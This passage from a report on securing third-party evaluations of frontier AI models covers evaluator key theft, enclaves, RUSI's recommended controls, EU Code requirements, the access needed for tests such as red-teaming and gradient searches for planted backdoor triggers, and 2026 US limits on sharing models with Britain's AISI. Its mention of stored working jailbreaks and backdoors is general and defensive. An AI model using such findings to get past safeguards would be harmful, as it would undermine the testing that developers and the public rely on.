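Tests can be set up to hide the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer, but on-site testing can't do both. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this approach with Anthropic and AISI in 2024, but they used GPT-2, a small model whose weights had been public for years.

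Charnock and colleagues say enclaves and similar tools must handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to run before anyone can rely on them at scale. For example, enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Charnock and colleagues also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. A developer might use one to prove that the model it released is the one the evaluator tested, without showing anyone the weights.

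An enclave does little to protect results once they leave it. If the agreed output includes full transcripts, the evaluator must protect the same transcripts as after an ordinary remote test. If the enclave released only a score, hackers would have much less to steal, but the evaluator couldn't read the model's replies to see why it had failed.

### Ordinary precautions

Simple limits on keys can prevent large losses. The thief who stole a key from METR in March 2026 used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks, or roughly $29,000 a day. At that rate, the thief could still have used about $400,000 if the key had expired after two weeks, while a $50,000 spending cap would have stopped the theft in less than two days. Expiry dates are more useful against forgotten accounts than against a thief who starts immediately.

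Hardware security keys, small devices that staff plug in or tap to log in, protect people's accounts but not the API keys that programs use to query a model. A developer can limit the use of stolen API keys by rejecting requests from outside the evaluator's network.

Storing less is probably the best protection for findings. An evaluator could delete raw transcripts once it has checked its conclusions, and store working jailbreaks on a separate system that only a few people can open. It could also read the developer's documents on the developer's own system, as American banks have asked their regulators to do. A deletion deadline has to cover backups, email and chat as well as the main archive.

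Fast breach notification limits the damage after a theft. A developer that learns within hours that someone has copied an evaluator's list of jailbreaks can start fixing the flaws before anyone uses them. If it learns months later, as some victims of hacked regulators did, attackers may already have used them.

New government rules on reporting breaches may not cover evaluators. Butcher reports that Britain planned to tighten the requirement for companies running critical national infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. In the US, President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. An evaluator is not a developer and does not obviously count as critical infrastructure, so its contract with the developer will probably have to set the deadline for reporting a breach.

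### The controls RUSI recommends

Hurel and colleagues recommend controls for most of the risks in their access–risk matrix. They divide the controls into technical, procedural and contractual measures and assign responsibility for each group. The table lists some of these controls.

| Risk | Developer's responsibility | Joint responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Enclaves, watermarked outputs, systems that block exports | Staff screening, session logs, rules for storing and destroying data |
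| Capability reconstruction | Access limited to the task, need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | A contractual ban on logging outputs for distillation |
| Jailbreaks | Isolated fine-tuning | Time-limited testing, agreed procedures for disclosing flaws |
| Weaponisation | Tiers of access based on clearance or the scope of the test | Vetting, a deadline in hours for telling the developer about dangerous abilities |
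| Accidental exposure | Tools that detect and block data leaks | Security training, incident notification |
| Credential compromise | Hardware keys, multifactor login, minimal privileges | Monitoring for unusual activity, breach notification, a security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Keys that expire automatically | Regular checks for dormant accounts, a checklist for ending access |

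No group of controls is the evaluator's responsibility alone. That makes sense for the developer's own systems, but only the evaluator can secure its own email or delete its old drafts. Joint responsibility also makes it easier for each side to assume the other is handling a problem, which is roughly what happened when neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed that supposedly isolated tests had internet access.

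The recommendations do not address model manipulation separately, although Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access. Isolated fine-tuning would address part of that risk.

The most useful proposal against espionage is to require an assessment of an evaluator's security before the evaluator gets access. Hurel and colleagues want this done jointly and don't set a pass mark. A developer could reasonably ask a tester with a few days of black-box access to use hardware keys and have a deletion plan, and demand far more from an auditor who will keep the developer's training records.

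### What the rules require, and who checks

The clearest requirement is in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, under which outside evaluators should have adequate information security protocols and agree to protect confidential information. The code doesn't define "adequate". The developer chooses the evaluator, so it is the first to judge whether the evaluator's protocols are adequate, and the EU's AI Office can question that judgement when it supervises the developer.

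Strict security requirements for evaluators could leave some models without any outside test. Developers that have signed the Code must have independent evaluators test their models, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, and the other is for a developer that can't find a suitably qualified evaluator. If developers require very strong security from evaluators, more of them could use the second exemption.

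Under the Code, developers should also not store or analyse an evaluator's prompts and replies without permission. This protects the evaluator's independence and its private questions, but it makes a thief using the evaluator's key harder to spot. Two of RUSI's recommended controls, session logs and reviews of query patterns, depend on this sort of monitoring. The simplest solution is for the evaluator to allow monitoring of volume, timing and network location but not of the text.

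Other standards mostly concern the quality of testing. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, sets "minimum operating conditions", including enough technical access to assess the system, according to Charnock and colleagues. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include Britain, the US and the EU, published best practices for third-party evaluators in July of that year as part of its work on the science of evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) has described how its member companies arrange "secure" outside assessments. None of these bodies appears to inspect an evaluator's defences.

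Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models. In practice, the developer checks an evaluator's security, or the evaluator hires an auditor, as METR did. Tlaie and Farrell propose that national authorities, such as AI safety institutes, accredit evaluators. This would spare a small evaluator a different security review for every client. But an institute would be hard to justify as a judge of others' security if it had not published an independent review of its own.

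### What testers lose when access is limited

Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that testers who see only a model's outputs can't do a trustworthy audit. As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, such testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions shape which ones. They may also misjudge why the model gave a particular answer, because they don't know how it was built.

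Tlaie and Farrell describe what access different tests need. Some of the deeper tests use gradients, which measure how much a model's output would change if an input or an internal number changed slightly.

| Test | What it can reveal | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Requests that get past the safeguards | Black-box |
| Membership inference | Whether the training data included a particular item | Grey-box |
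| Gradient analysis | Hidden triggers that make the model misbehave | Grey-box or deeper |
| Comparison before and after fine-tuning | Whether further training makes the model less safe | Close to white-box |

If someone has planted a backdoor that makes a model misbehave when it reads a certain phrase, a black-box tester would have to guess the phrase, while a tester with access to gradients has some chance of finding it by searching for inputs that have a suspiciously large effect on the output.

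The case for wider access, which Charnock and colleagues also make, is convincing up to a point, but it rests mostly on what the techniques can do, and nobody can count the dangers that past evaluations missed. Many of the most dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack code, show up in a model's ordinary replies, so a tester with only black-box access can learn a lot from a model with its safeguards off.

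Limits on the number of queries have a cost that is easier to calculate. Imagine a model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in every 100 attempts, with each attempt independent of the others. The chance that a tester sees at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

If a model succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is about 39% with 50 attempts, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. A spending cap that cut the test from 300 attempts to 50 would make the tester much more likely to report, wrongly, that the model couldn't do the task. The cap should be based on the planned test, with a small margin, and the developer should be able to raise it quickly.

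Deleting transcripts also prevents others from repeating a test, as does an access key that expires after 10 days. Charnock and colleagues say researchers need lasting access to the same version of a model, even after a newer one replaces it, so that tests can be repeated. As a compromise, the developer could keep the old model and the evaluator's encrypted records, while the evaluator keeps only the decryption key. A thief would then have to break into both organizations to read the records.

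### Proposals for combining depth with security

Most proposals match an evaluator's access to the question being tested, which would limit the riskiest access to a few occasions. Charnock and colleagues do this with three access levels. They think the levels correspond to different standards in the EU Code, where "appropriate" access can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. On their reading, even black-box access could count as best practice, so a developer that wanted to share as little as possible would have some justification.

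Hurel and colleagues want evaluators to request only what each test needs, and developers to build systems that make it hard to extract anything more. They also want AI testers to work more closely with cybersecurity specialists, who have dealt with stolen passwords and forgotten accounts for decades. Another suggestion is to share information about security incidents across the industry, modeled on the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies coordinate against terrorist content. An evaluator that discovered a phishing campaign could then warn the others.

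Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may lack staff with the time or experience to set up the safeguards, and suggest common standards and a dedicated liaison for each evaluation. Evaluators have the same staffing problem and much smaller budgets. Developers could reasonably pay for the security they demand, preferably through a shared fund so that evaluators don't depend on the company they are testing.

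The best combination for most tests is probably structured remote access with a capped, short-lived key and strict limits on what the evaluator keeps afterwards. Enclaves may eventually be better. Classified facilities make sense for the few tests that use state secrets, and on-site visits make sense for reading a developer's most sensitive papers.

### The White House request of September 2026

A government can also stop access altogether. Kelly (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that Anthropic had left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. METR, which is based in the US, did test it.

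On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan.

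A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and added that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier ...". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, gave the same security reason. Neither explanation suggests that the White House was responding to a breach at AISI. It seems to have been worried about what the models could do to American computers, rather than about the British keeping information secret.

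It is less clear whether the policy explains what happened with Mythos 5.1. Butcher says a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict the model, though most other reports call the decision a request. The decision became public about two weeks after news of the restriction, but an official described it as standing policy, which may mean it already applied. Anthropic said at the time that it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access.

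The Telegraph reported the White House's reversal on 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story. Butcher, summarising the Telegraph, attributes the reversal to private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the change covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

There had been another sudden stop earlier in the year. In June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had revoked access to two of its frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a Commerce Department directive. Stan also cites a Bloomberg report that the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

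The September request needed no new law and no accusation against AISI. A theft has already led some American banks to send their regulator less. A theft from AISI would give a developer a much better reason to withhold its next model, and the White House a much better reason to ask it to.
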